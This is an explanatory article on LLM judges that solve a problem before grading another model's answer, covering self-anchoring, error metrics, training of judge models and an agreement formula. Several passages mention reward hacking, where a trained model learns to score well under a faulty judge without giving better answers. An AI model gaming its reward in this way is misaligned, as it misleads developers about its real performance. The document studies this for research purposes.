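# Solve-then-judge grading: AI judges that work the problem before they grade it

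## What solve-then-judge grading is

In solve-then-judge grading, one language model, the judge, grades another model's answer, called the candidate answer. The judge first solves the problem itself, then compares its solution with the candidate answer. The method depends heavily on the judge's solution, which nobody checks. If that solution is wrong, the judge grades the candidate answer against a wrong answer key.

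MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions for language models, includes a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula halves the absolute value of a sum, which here is −3 − 3 = −6, so the area is 3. MT-Bench came with model answers written by GPT-4. In its answer to this question, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 3 − 3 = 0, and concluded that the three points lie on one line and form no triangle. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 of these model answers, from the mathematics and reasoning questions, and found 15 either wrong or inconsistent.

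Suppose the judge grades three candidate solutions. Candidate A's answer is 3. Candidate B's is 6 because it omits the halving step. Candidate C's is 0 because it loses the same minus sign as GPT-4's solution. The judge accepts a candidate exactly when its answer matches the judge's own. It grades all three twice, first using the correct solution as its own and then using GPT-4's.

| Candidate | Judge's own solution is 3 | Judge's own solution is 0 |
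|---|---|---|
| A: 3 (correct) | accepts, rightly | rejects, wrongly |
| B: 6 (wrong) | rejects, rightly | rejects, rightly |
| C: 0 (wrong, by the judge's own slip) | rejects, rightly | accepts, wrongly |

With the right solution, the judge makes no mistakes. With the wrong one, it rejects the only correct answer and accepts one of the two wrong ones. It rejects B both times, but the second time only because 6 doesn't match 0 either. A judge with a wrong solution can therefore still catch wrong answers, as long as they differ from its own. Someone who counted only the errors it caught could miss its grading mistakes.

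In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) similarly sort real gradings into four groups, by whether the judge can answer the question itself and whether the candidate is right. When the judge is wrong, B and C fall into the same group, but the table gives them opposite verdicts, because the verdict also depends on whether the candidate's wrong answer matches the judge's.

### What the verdicts are for

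One use is in benchmarks, where a judge grades many models' answers to a fixed set of questions. Some benchmarks give the judge the correct answer, so it only has to compare each model's answer with that one. MT-Bench was intended to work this way for its mathematics questions, with the results described above.

Developers also use judges to choose among a model's many answers to the same question, discarding those the judge marks wrong. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew 64 answers per problem and kept only those the judge accepted. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the judge, this filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Such filtering is needed only when the correct answer is unknown, so the judge must grade against some other standard.

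In training, the verdict becomes a reward, the number the model is trained to increase. The judge's mistakes do more harm here, because the model learns from them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a small model trained under a Qwen2.5-7B judge. The model's answer to a word problem was correct until the last sum, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer, and that reward encourages the model to give more answers of the same kind.

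A pointwise judge grades a single answer with a verdict or a score, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two answers. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained both kinds. Their pointwise judge scores an answer from 0 to 10, and their main pairwise judge names a winner. Pairwise verdicts are known to be sensitive to position and can flip when the two answers swap places, so Krumdick and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and counted a tie if the winner changed.

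The judge's own solution affects pairwise and pointwise grading differently. If the triangle judge with the wrong solution compares A and C, it picks C, which matches its answer of 0. If it compares A and B, neither matches, so it has to choose on some other basis, perhaps the working or the presentation, and it may well pick A. A pointwise judge with the same wrong solution rejects A if it follows the matching rule.

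### Four reference conditions

A reference answer is an answer that the judge receives as the standard for comparison. Experiments on solving first mostly vary this one ingredient, and the later comparisons use four versions of it:

- No reference. The judge sees the question and the candidate, and nobody tells it to solve the problem first. This is holistic judgment. The judge may still reason before its verdict.
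- A self-written reference. The judge's own answer serves as the standard, unchecked. The judge may write it in a separate run beforehand or at the top of the same response that ends in the verdict.
- A verified reference. A person has written the answer, or has checked one that a model wrote.
- A deliberately wrong reference. Someone has altered a good answer so that it still reads well but reaches a different result.

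Krumdick and colleagues tested all four with nearly the same prompt. Their judges, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, graded answers to general mathematics and reasoning questions and to a new set of business and finance questions. In the verified condition, they mostly used references written by people. They also tried GPT-4o's own answers after people had confirmed them as correct, and found no statistically significant difference from the human-written references on the same questions, so whether a reference has been checked seems to matter more than who wrote it.

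The deliberately wrong reference is useful because it imitates, under controlled conditions, what happens when the judge's own solution is wrong. The experimenter knows which references are bad and can hold the questions and candidates fixed. The imitation is imperfect because a mistake that a person plants may differ from those the judge tends to make, and so may match the mistakes in the candidates less often.

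A judge with no reference may solve the problem unasked, so the first condition does not fully rule out solving. Zhou and colleagues used a prompt that told judges to identify mistakes and said nothing about solving. In one of their cases, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The answer is 1/3, because two of the six balls then in Bob's bag are the colour that Alice moved. The candidate's answer was 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, stated that two of the six outcomes were favourable, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and marked the candidate wrong.

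Training can produce the same behavior. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded judges for correct verdicts, the judges came to compare answers against references they had generated themselves. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and models every judge without a reference as a hidden solver, which bases its verdict on whether an answer agrees with its own conclusion. The model applies only to questions with a single right answer and excludes cases where a quick local check is enough. Candidate B is such a case, since a judge could notice the missing half without knowing the area.

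The first two conditions therefore differ in whether judges must solve the problem first or only sometimes do. If the two groups score alike, solving may not matter, or both groups may have been solving.

### Counting the mistakes

False rejection means marking a correct answer wrong, as happened with A. False acceptance means marking a wrong answer correct, as happened with C. Papers often report the same information as a "true positive rate", the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and a "false positive rate", the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

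Suppose a judge falsely rejects 10% of correct answers and falsely accepts 50% of wrong ones. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, then depends on what the judge happens to be grading:

| | 80 correct and 20 wrong answers | 20 correct and 80 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Plain accuracy | 82% | 58% |
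| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted (here 90%) and the share of wrong answers rejected (here 50%). It doesn't depend on the mix of correct and wrong answers. A judge that accepted everything would reach 80% plain accuracy on the first batch, but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss.

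*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure for choosing judges, partly because a judge's errors shrink the measured gap between two models. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For the judge in the table, that factor is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so two models whose true scores are 10 points apart would look 4 points apart, assuming the judge errs at the same rates on both.

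Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree, corrected for chance. Here it compares the judge with the true labels. The formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the first batch, the judge agrees with the labels on 82% of answers. It accepts 82 of the 100 answers, and 80 of the 100 are correct. If its verdicts were independent of the labels, the expected agreement would be 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 69.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.42.

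Krumdick and colleagues use kappa to measure agreement with human graders. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. These figures can be compared fairly because they come from the same questions. Comparing kappas from different sets of questions takes more care. The questions a judge fails are likely to be harder, with fewer correct candidates among them, and the table shows that kappa can fall for that reason alone.

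Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. A judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 50% of wrong ones scores 70%, and so does a judge with those rates swapped, though a developer would use the two quite differently. Solving first can raise one error rate while lowering the other, so it helps to see both.

The triangle judge with the wrong solution does worse than chance. It accepts none of the correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. This is a toy case, but Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracies below 50% on hard reasoning questions with only a few answer options. They explain that the judges kept getting the questions wrong and graded answers by matching them against their own wrong solutions.

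### Self-anchoring

Self-anchoring is the influence of a judge's own solution on its verdict, whether or not that solution is right. In the triangle example, the judge's solution completely determines the verdict. Real judges are less consistent. Krumdick and colleagues found a few that identified a deliberately wrong reference as wrong and still graded the candidate correctly.

The term comes from psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, just after a wheel of fortune had stopped at 10 or 65. The group that saw 10 estimated 25%, and the group that saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, so any influence it had was a mistake. A judge's own solution, however, is often informative. The same influence that makes the judge reject A when its solution is 0 makes it reject C when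 its solution is 3, and the second effect is desirable.

Self-anchoring differs from anchoring on an earlier score, in which a score that someone else put in the prompt influences the judge. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts with and without a note that the text was a revision with a low earlier score. Seven gave lower scores with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell the most, by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 5. The earlier scores were random, and the effect did not depend on a judge having its own solution.

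Self-anchoring also differs from a judge's preference for its own writing style, which depends on who wrote the candidate answer. Self-anchoring can affect the grading of anyone's answer. The two are hard to separate in data, because when a model grades its own answer against its own reference, both may well contain the same mistake. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and that the gap was particularly large when they used a self-written reference or none. Some of the apparent self-preference in such figures may be repeated error.

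Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a judge that can see the candidate's answer can drift towards it, even when told to recompute, unless the judge commits to its own answer first. A "self-written" reference can therefore be influenced by the candidate's answer, in which case agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

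## How judges are prompted and trained to solve first

A judge can arrive at its own solution in four ways. Its developer may tell it to solve the problem and then give its verdict in the same response, with the candidate answers already in the prompt. The developer may instead have it solve the problem in a separate call, from the question alone, and then paste the result into the grading prompt as a reference. The judge may solve the problem without being told to. Finally, it may have been trained to solve problems before grading. What the judge has read before it starts solving matters a good deal, and the first evidence of this dates from 2023.

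### Three prompts for ten mathematics questions

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-4 could stand in for human graders. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. It was weaker at grading mathematics, partly because some problems were too hard for it, but it also misgraded answers to elementary problems that it solved correctly when asked directly.

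In one example, Benjamin buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45, which comes to $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, which had not been told to solve the problem, declared $295 correct before setting out the calculation. It got the subtotals right ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295. In another example, the question was whether bananas cost more than apples and oranges, given that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas. Both candidates wrongly answered "false" and GPT-4 agreed, although it answered "true" when it solved the problem on its own.

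Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies on ten mathematics questions. The candidate answers came from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, two small models of the time. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 gradings per prompt.

| Prompt | What GPT-4 does first | Criteria in the prompt | Wrong answers called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Compares the two candidates | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, detail | 14 of 20 |
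| Solve first | Solves the question step by step, with the candidates in view | Correctness and helpfulness | 6 of 20 |
| Separate reference | Compares the candidates with a solution that GPT-4 wrote in an earlier call | Correctness and helpfulness | 3 of 20 |

The drop from 14 to 6 is large, but some of it may come from changes to the prompt other than solving first. The default prompt asks GPT-4 to weigh depth, creativity and detail, which might lead it to forgive a wrong total in a well-presented answer. The other two prompts narrow the criteria and tell GPT-4 to identify and correct mistakes.

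The solve-first and separate-reference prompts are nearly identical apart from where the solution comes from, so comparing them better isolates the effect of that difference. But the gap between them is only three gradings. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 45% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the 20 gradings as independent when each question appears twice. The experiment also counted only false acceptances, so these failure rates would not include any false rejections.

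### What a separate call changes

One case that Zheng and colleagues print is more persuasive than the three-grading gap. The question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds for x between −15 and 5, so the answer is the 19 integers from −14 to 4. Candidate A answered 19 with no working, while Candidate B worked out the correct range but counted 20 integers in it.

Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to solve the question independently before judging, but it wrote out B's solution almost word for word, including the miscount, and then ruled that B was right and A was wrong. When they asked it the question without the candidates' answers, it split the problem into two cases, counted 10 integers in one and 9 in the other, and answered 19. They found that the judge repeated a candidate's exact mistake in many cases.

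The reason lies in how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it, including the prompt. For a pairwise judge with question x and candidates a and b, the probability of a response made up of tokens j₁, j₂ and so on is

P(response | x, a, b) = P(j₁ | x, a, b) × P(j₂ | x, a, b, j₁) × P(j₃ | x, a, b, j₁, j₂) × …

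In the solve-first prompt, the judge begins its response with its own solution, and every token of that solution depends on candidates a and b. Telling the judge to work independently doesn't remove the candidates from the prompt. A separate call that omits them samples the solution from P(solution | x), so the judge can't copy from them.

This method can still fail in two ways. The judge may independently make the same mistake as the candidate, because models tend to make similar mistakes. The judge may also solve the problem correctly but then, in the grading call, where it sees the reference and the candidates together, trust a candidate's wrong answer over the reference. Either could have caused the three remaining failures in the experiment.

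The developer can also reuse a separate solution for every candidate, and people can check it, as Krumdick and colleagues later did with MT-Bench's solutions. But a mistake in a reused solution affects every candidate for that question, whereas a judge that solves the problem afresh each time may get it right on some tries.

### The Arena-Hard prompt

Researchers soon applied the instruction to solve first beyond mathematics. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard-Auto from 500 difficult requests that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model and rates its preference on a five-point scale. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgments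 per model.

The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge generate its own solution before it gives a judgment, which Li and colleagues say makes the judgments more consistent. The judge does both in a single pass, with both candidate answers in view. Three of the researchers had also worked on MT-Bench, but they chose this method over a separately generated reference solution, which had done slightly better in 2023. Separate references would have required a one-time set of 500 extra solutions.

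The judge's own answer also plays a different role here. Li and colleagues selected requests for creativity as well as for qualities such as technical accuracy and problem-solving. Some of the requests ask for things like a computer game, and there may be hundreds of good answers. The judge can then use its own game only as an example of a reasonable answer, not as an answer key. Self-anchoring could still occur in a milder form if the judge marks down a good game because it differs from its own.

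*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) adopted the Arena-Hard prompt and tested it on 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer to the same hard question. GPT-4o, also acting as the judge, picked the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs with the Arena-Hard prompt and in 50.9% with a plain prompt. The gain was largest in mathematics (from 66% to 75%), while on code the score fell by a single pair. The plain prompt asked for a preference with no explanation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of solving the problem first from the effect of reasoning before judging.

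Tan and colleagues also had the models answer the questions directly and compared the results with their judging under the Arena-Hard prompt:

| Model | Solves code | Judges code | Solves mathematics | Judges mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 60% | 59% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 61% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 26% | 38% | 64% |

On code, all three models did better at writing a correct program than at picking the correct one of two. This looks like the MT-Bench finding again, a year later and with stronger models, but the gap could have other explanations. Two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge's own program is hard to use as an answer key even when it works. Tan and colleagues also scored judging more strictly, by counting a verdict as wrong if it changed when the two answers swapped places.

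On mathematics, however, all three models judge better than they solve. Seeing the candidate answers can evidently also help. A judge told that one of two answers is right has far fewer possibilities to consider than a solver starting from scratch, and a worked solution may contain a step the judge would not have found.

### What DeepSeek used it for

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) also used the Arena-Hard prompt format to prepare data for a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers to the same request four times, with the answers randomly assigned to first and second place. DeepSeek-AI averaged the four scores and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs.

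The company calls all of these non-reasoning questions. The helpfulness questions in its training data covered creative writing, editing, factual question answering and role-play. If DeepSeek-V3 followed the Arena-Hard format in full, it wrote its own story or edit before comparing the two candidates. The reward model trained on these labels writes no answer and only outputs a number. DeepSeek-V3's own answers could therefore influence DeepSeek-R1 only indirectly, by affecting which answer in a pair got the better label.

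DeepSeek-AI avoided trained reward models for mathematics, code and logic because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. Instead, a program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with known ones and ran its code on test cases. For the same reason, DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards for other subjects only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Zheng and colleagues had introduced the solve-first instruction to improve the grading of mathematics, but it helped to train DeepSeek-R1 on most other subjects instead.

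### RM-R1: solve only if the question calls for it

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, took the opposite view of where solving belongs. RM-R1 is a family of pairwise judges, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, that they built to serve as reward models. The standard version follows these steps:

1. It sorts the question into one of two types. "Reasoning" covers mathematics, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. "Chat" covers open-ended or factual conversation, changes of style, safety questions and general requests for help.
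2. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem and states a final answer. For a chat question, it writes a list of grading criteria, gives each a weight and justifies the choice.
3. It compares the two candidates with its solution or its criteria, quoting or paraphrasing them as it goes.
4. It names the winner.

RM-R1 does all of this in one response with both candidates in the prompt, so it could copy a candidate's mistake, as GPT-4 did. The sorting step adds another risk because the types aren't clearly separated. In one printed example, RM-R1 classed a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease as chat, even though the question has right and wrong answers. It gave accuracy a weight of 40%, then marked one candidate down for listing symptoms it judged atypical. It graded against its own medical knowledge without first writing down an answer.

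RM-R1 is trained in two stages. In the first, it learns by imitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning and verdicts for nearly 9,000 pairs whose better answer was already known. It reached the wrong verdict on about a quarter of them, mostly on the harder chat questions. Chen and colleagues gave those cases to OpenAI's o3 with the correct verdict, and o3 wrote new reasoning that led to it. Some of the reasoning that RM-R1 imitates was therefore written by a model that had already been given the verdict, which is the reverse of solving first.

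The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and a reward strengthens whatever worked. It uses about 64,000 pairs. The judge writes seven responses for each pair, and each response earns +1 if it names the better answer and −1 if it does not. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

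Suppose five of the seven responses name the better answer. The average reward is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each of the five has an advantage of about 0.63, and each of the other two has an advantage of about −1.58. Training then makes every token in the five responses more likely and every token in the other two less likely, including the tokens of the judge's solution.

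This reward doesn't check whether the judge's solution is right. The triangle judge from the previous section calculated the area incorrectly as 0, but it may still pick the correct answer, 3, over the incorrect 6. If it does, it earns +1, and training strengthens the faulty calculation along with the choice. Reinforcement learning improves the judge's solutions only to the extent that right solutions lead to right verdicts more often than wrong solutions do.

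Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their method on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Version | Accuracy on reasoning questions | Average over all four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| The same, with grading criteria for every question | 94.2% | 90.1% |
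| The same, with sorting, and solving for reasoning questions | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement on reasoning questions came from reinforcement learning with a plain prompt that mentioned neither solving nor criteria. Having the judge sort the questions and solve the reasoning ones added 2.1 points over the version that wrote criteria for everything. But the judge also stopped writing criteria for the reasoning questions, and no version added solving alone, so we can't tell from the table how much of the 2.1 points came from solving. The judge with the plain prompt may also have been solving problems already.

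A second set of RM-R1 judges suggests that strong reasoning models may not need the instruction. Chen and colleagues built these on Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. Their prompt has no sorting and no order to solve, and simply has the model evaluate the two answers and finish with a verdict. On the mathematics questions of RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors, the results were:

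| Size | Told to sort and solve | Reasoning model, not told |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 67.0% | 83.9% |
| 14 billion | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 32 billion | 80.2% | 91.8% |

The smallest judge without the instruction to solve first beat the largest judge with it. The underlying models differ, so this doesn't show that the instruction does harm. DeepSeek's imitation training used 800,000 examples, while the other judges' used fewer than 9,000. The reasoning models may also solve the problems without being told to, because they learned to do so in training.

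### Judges that nobody told to solve

If the reward depends only on the verdict, a judge can develop its own grading method, and the evidence so far is mixed on which method it settles on. Whitehouse and colleagues' J1 judges began writing their own reference answers during training. *Reward Reasoning Model*, from the same year, describes judges that seem to have moved away from doing so.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) starts from the same DeepSeek-trained Qwen models as the second set of RM-R1 judges, with the same reward of +1 or −1. The prompt has the judge analyse two answers for accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness and similar qualities. To see how training changed the reasoning, the researchers searched the judges' responses for telltale words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and grouped these into four patterns. They report the share of responses that contained each pattern, for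 the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Pattern | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the problem down | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Comparing options | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Checking earlier steps | 52.8% | 63.3% |
| Switching approach | 33.7% | 40.6% |

The researchers read the first row as a sign that the untrained model tended to work on the problem directly, while the trained judge did so less and compared the two answers more. That would make sense for a pairwise judge. If two solutions agree for three steps and differ at the fourth, the judge can often choose between them by checking the fourth step, without solving the rest. A reward for correct verdicts would favour this shortcut wherever it works.

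Keyword counts are a crude measure of solving, however, because a judge can work out an answer without using any of the listed words. In one of the printed examples, the trained judge compares two programs that test whether a number is a power of three. It tries one of them on some inputs, considers an alternative, and writes that neither candidate "provided that solution", so it seems to have had its own solution by then.

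J1 and the Reward Reasoning Models also started from different kinds of model. The Reward Reasoning Models started from models that already solved problems at length, so training could reduce how much they solved. The J1 judges in the paper's comparisons are Llama models, which had no comparable training in long reasoning and may have had more to gain from learning to solve. This is a guess, and testing it would require running the same training on both kinds of model and counting actual solutions instead of keywords.

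Reasoning before the verdict helps these judges on problems that have a right answer. The researchers trained a second judge on the same data and base models to give its verdict immediately. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the judge that reasoned first scored 90.0% to the immediate judge's 79.5% at 7 billion parameters, and 98.3% to 90.9% at 32 billion. In the easier chat category, the immediate judge was slightly ahead at the larger size (96.1% to 94.7%).

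### Graders that already hold the answer

When developers have a trusted answer key, they usually don't have the judge solve the problem first. The separate-reference prompt in MT-Bench omits the instruction to solve the problem and has the judge begin by comparing the candidates with the reference. DeepSeek-AI also left out the solving step when it selected around 600,000 reasoning examples for training DeepSeek-R1. A program could check some of the answers. For others, DeepSeek-V3 received the question, the known answer and the candidate, and classified the candidate as correct or incorrect. The prompt defines "correct" as agreement with the reference and doesn't instruct the judge to work out its own answer.

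The case against solving first is that a judge with an answer key gains nothing it needs when its solution matches the key, and has to decide which to believe when they differ. Suppose the key is right 99% of the time, the judge solves 80% of the problems, and their errors are independent. The key is right and the judge wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. A judge that trusted itself over the key would therefore be wrong in about 96% of the cases where exactly one of them is right.

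If the key is right only 60% of the time and the judge 80%, the key is right and the judge wrong in 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% of cases, while the judge is right and the key wrong in 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%. The judge would then do better to trust its own answer. Under these assumptions, the break-even point is where the two are equally reliable, so keeping the judge from solving the problem makes sense only if the key is more reliable than the judge.

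A developer may want to forbid the judge from solving the problem, because judges sometimes do so unasked and then contradict the answer key. DeepSeek-AI included such a ban in a related prompt, which had DeepSeek-V3 turn another model's rough reasoning into a readable solution. The prompt ends by telling DeepSeek-V3 not to try to solve the question itself. DeepSeek-AI had already filtered the reasoning for correct final answers, so solving the question again could do little except introduce mistakes. This was an editing task, but the same logic applies to grading.

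Even with an answer key, a judge may have to do some calculation, such as working out that 0.375 and 3/8 are the same number or that two algebraic expressions are equal. This is much less work than solving the problem, and a mistake does less harm because the judge only has to compare two given answers.

The judge also has little chance of solving some questions. In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) generated questions whose answers are scattered over several Wikipedia articles, so answering one took about five searches on average. Their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each answer with the reference answer. A judge that tried to answer such a question from memory would mostly be guessing.

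The answer key in this case also came from a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote each question and its answer and then tried to answer the question four times with a search tool. Xu and colleagues kept the question if at least one attempt reached the same answer. This check removes many bad questions, but it can miss a mistake that the model makes both when writing the answer and when searching for it. The judge, which doesn't try to solve the question itself, then grades against a wrong key.

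## How agreement with the judge's solution becomes a verdict

A judge that solves the problem first can make a mistake in its own solution or in comparing that solution with the candidate. Chen and colleagues set aside comparison mistakes and assume the judge always follows its own answer. They then derive a short formula that relates how well the judge can grade to how well it solves.

### The agreement model

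The formula applies to a question with k possible answers, one of them correct. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The judge works out its own answer. The probability that this answer is right is the judge's competence, c, and it doesn't depend on what the candidate answered.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to reach any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
3. The judge accepts the candidate exactly when their answers match.

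If the candidate answer is correct, it matches the judge's answer only when the judge is also correct, so the judge accepts a share c of correct answers. If the candidate answer is wrong, it matches only when the judge is also wrong, which happens with probability 1 − c, and chose the same one of the k − 1 wrong answers. The judge therefore accepts a share (1 − c)/(k − 1) of wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues measure the quality of the verdicts by AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random: AUC is the probability that the judge scores the correct one higher, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. If the judge only accepts or rejects, AUC is the same number as balanced accuracy, and the two acceptance shares give

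AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

This is above one half exactly when c is above 1/k. With four options, the judge has to solve more than 25% of the questions correctly, where 25% is the rate expected from guessing.

A judge with the same solving ability separates right answers from wrong ones better when there are more possible answers. A judge that solves 60% of questions has an AUC of 0.60 with two options and 0.73 with four. In free text, where two independent mistakes almost never match, AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, where c is the share of questions the judge solves, or 0.80 for this judge. Random noise in a judge's scores moves AUC towards 0.5 but not past it, so Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit that they don't expect real judges to reach.

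### Shared errors

The assumption that mistakes are evenly spread is the least realistic of the three. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if errors were evenly spread. The rate was above a third for 97.5% of pairs. Most of these models are now old, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also shared some of their confident mistakes on 46 graduate-level science questions, though the counts were small.

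For this reason, Chen and colleagues also give a general form of the formula. It uses the shared-error rate, ρ, which is the probability that the judge's answer equals the candidate's when the candidate is wrong:

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − ρ)

The same expression gives the success rate of a pairwise judge that is given one correct and one wrong answer, picks the one that matches its own, and chooses between them at random if neither does.

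The judge now beats chance only if c is greater than ρ. Suppose a judge solves 40% of four-option questions. If errors are evenly spread, ρ is 0.60/3 = 0.20 and AUC is 0.60. If the judge and the candidate choose the same wrong option in 80% of the cases where both are wrong, ρ is 0.48 and AUC falls to 0.46. The judge then grades worse than chance, even though its competence is well above the 25% threshold. So if errors coincide at least as often as they would when evenly spread, competence above 1/k is necessary for useful verdicts but doesn't guarantee them.

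Kim and colleagues also applied the matching rule by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. If errors were independent and evenly spread over four options, an imperfect judge would understate the accuracy of every model that scores above 25%, because it would reject more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. The judges instead tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understate that of stronger ones. This pattern requires models to fail on the same questions, choose the same wrong options, or both.

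### Break-even with holistic judgment

Suppose a judge with a competence of 0.7 grades 1,000 answers to four-option questions, 600 of them correct and 400 wrong. The table compares it with a holistic judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves first, evenly spread errors (ρ = 0.10) | 420 | 40 | 78% | 0.80 |
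| Solves first, shared errors (ρ = 0.25) | 420 | 100 | 72% | 0.725 |
| Holistic | 540 | 200 | 74% | 0.70 |

When errors are evenly spread, solving first has higher balanced accuracy and higher plain accuracy than holistic judging. At ρ = 0.25, its balanced accuracy is still higher, but its plain accuracy is lower. The holistic judge accepts 120 more correct answers and 100 more wrong ones, so it gets 20 more verdicts right overall.

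If the holistic judge accepts a share h of correct answers and f of wrong ones, solving first gives higher balanced accuracy when

c − ρ > h − f

Here h − f is 0.4, so with ρ at 0.25 the judge has to solve more than 65% of the questions. With evenly spread errors, 55% would be enough. Solving first would also have higher plain accuracy if fewer than about 56% of the candidates were correct.

A judge that is wrong 30% of the time overall is likely to be wrong more often on the questions that the candidate missed, so a shared-error rate (ρ) of 0.25 is plausible. If the judge failed on 42% of those questions and chose the candidate's option in 60% of its failures (Kim and colleagues' average), ρ would be 0.25.

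### Missed matches and second thoughts

Real judges don't always recognise when an answer matches their own solution, and they don't always base their verdict on that solution. Chen and colleagues' formula covers neither case, so the two extensions below add them to the model.

Suppose a correct candidate matches a correct solution only with probability m. This can easily happen with programs, since two working programs may look nothing alike. The judge then accepts a share c × m of correct answers instead of c. With c = 0.7 and m = 0.9, it accepts 63% of correct answers, or 378 of the 600. If ρ stays at 0.25, balanced accuracy drops below the holistic judge's 0.70, to 0.69.

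Suppose the judge sometimes ignores its solution and judges holistically. If it does so at random, its two acceptance shares are weighted averages of the two methods' shares. Its balanced accuracy is then also a weighted average, so it can't exceed that of the better method. For example, if the two methods have balanced accuracies of 0.725 and 0.70, using each half the time gives 0.7125.

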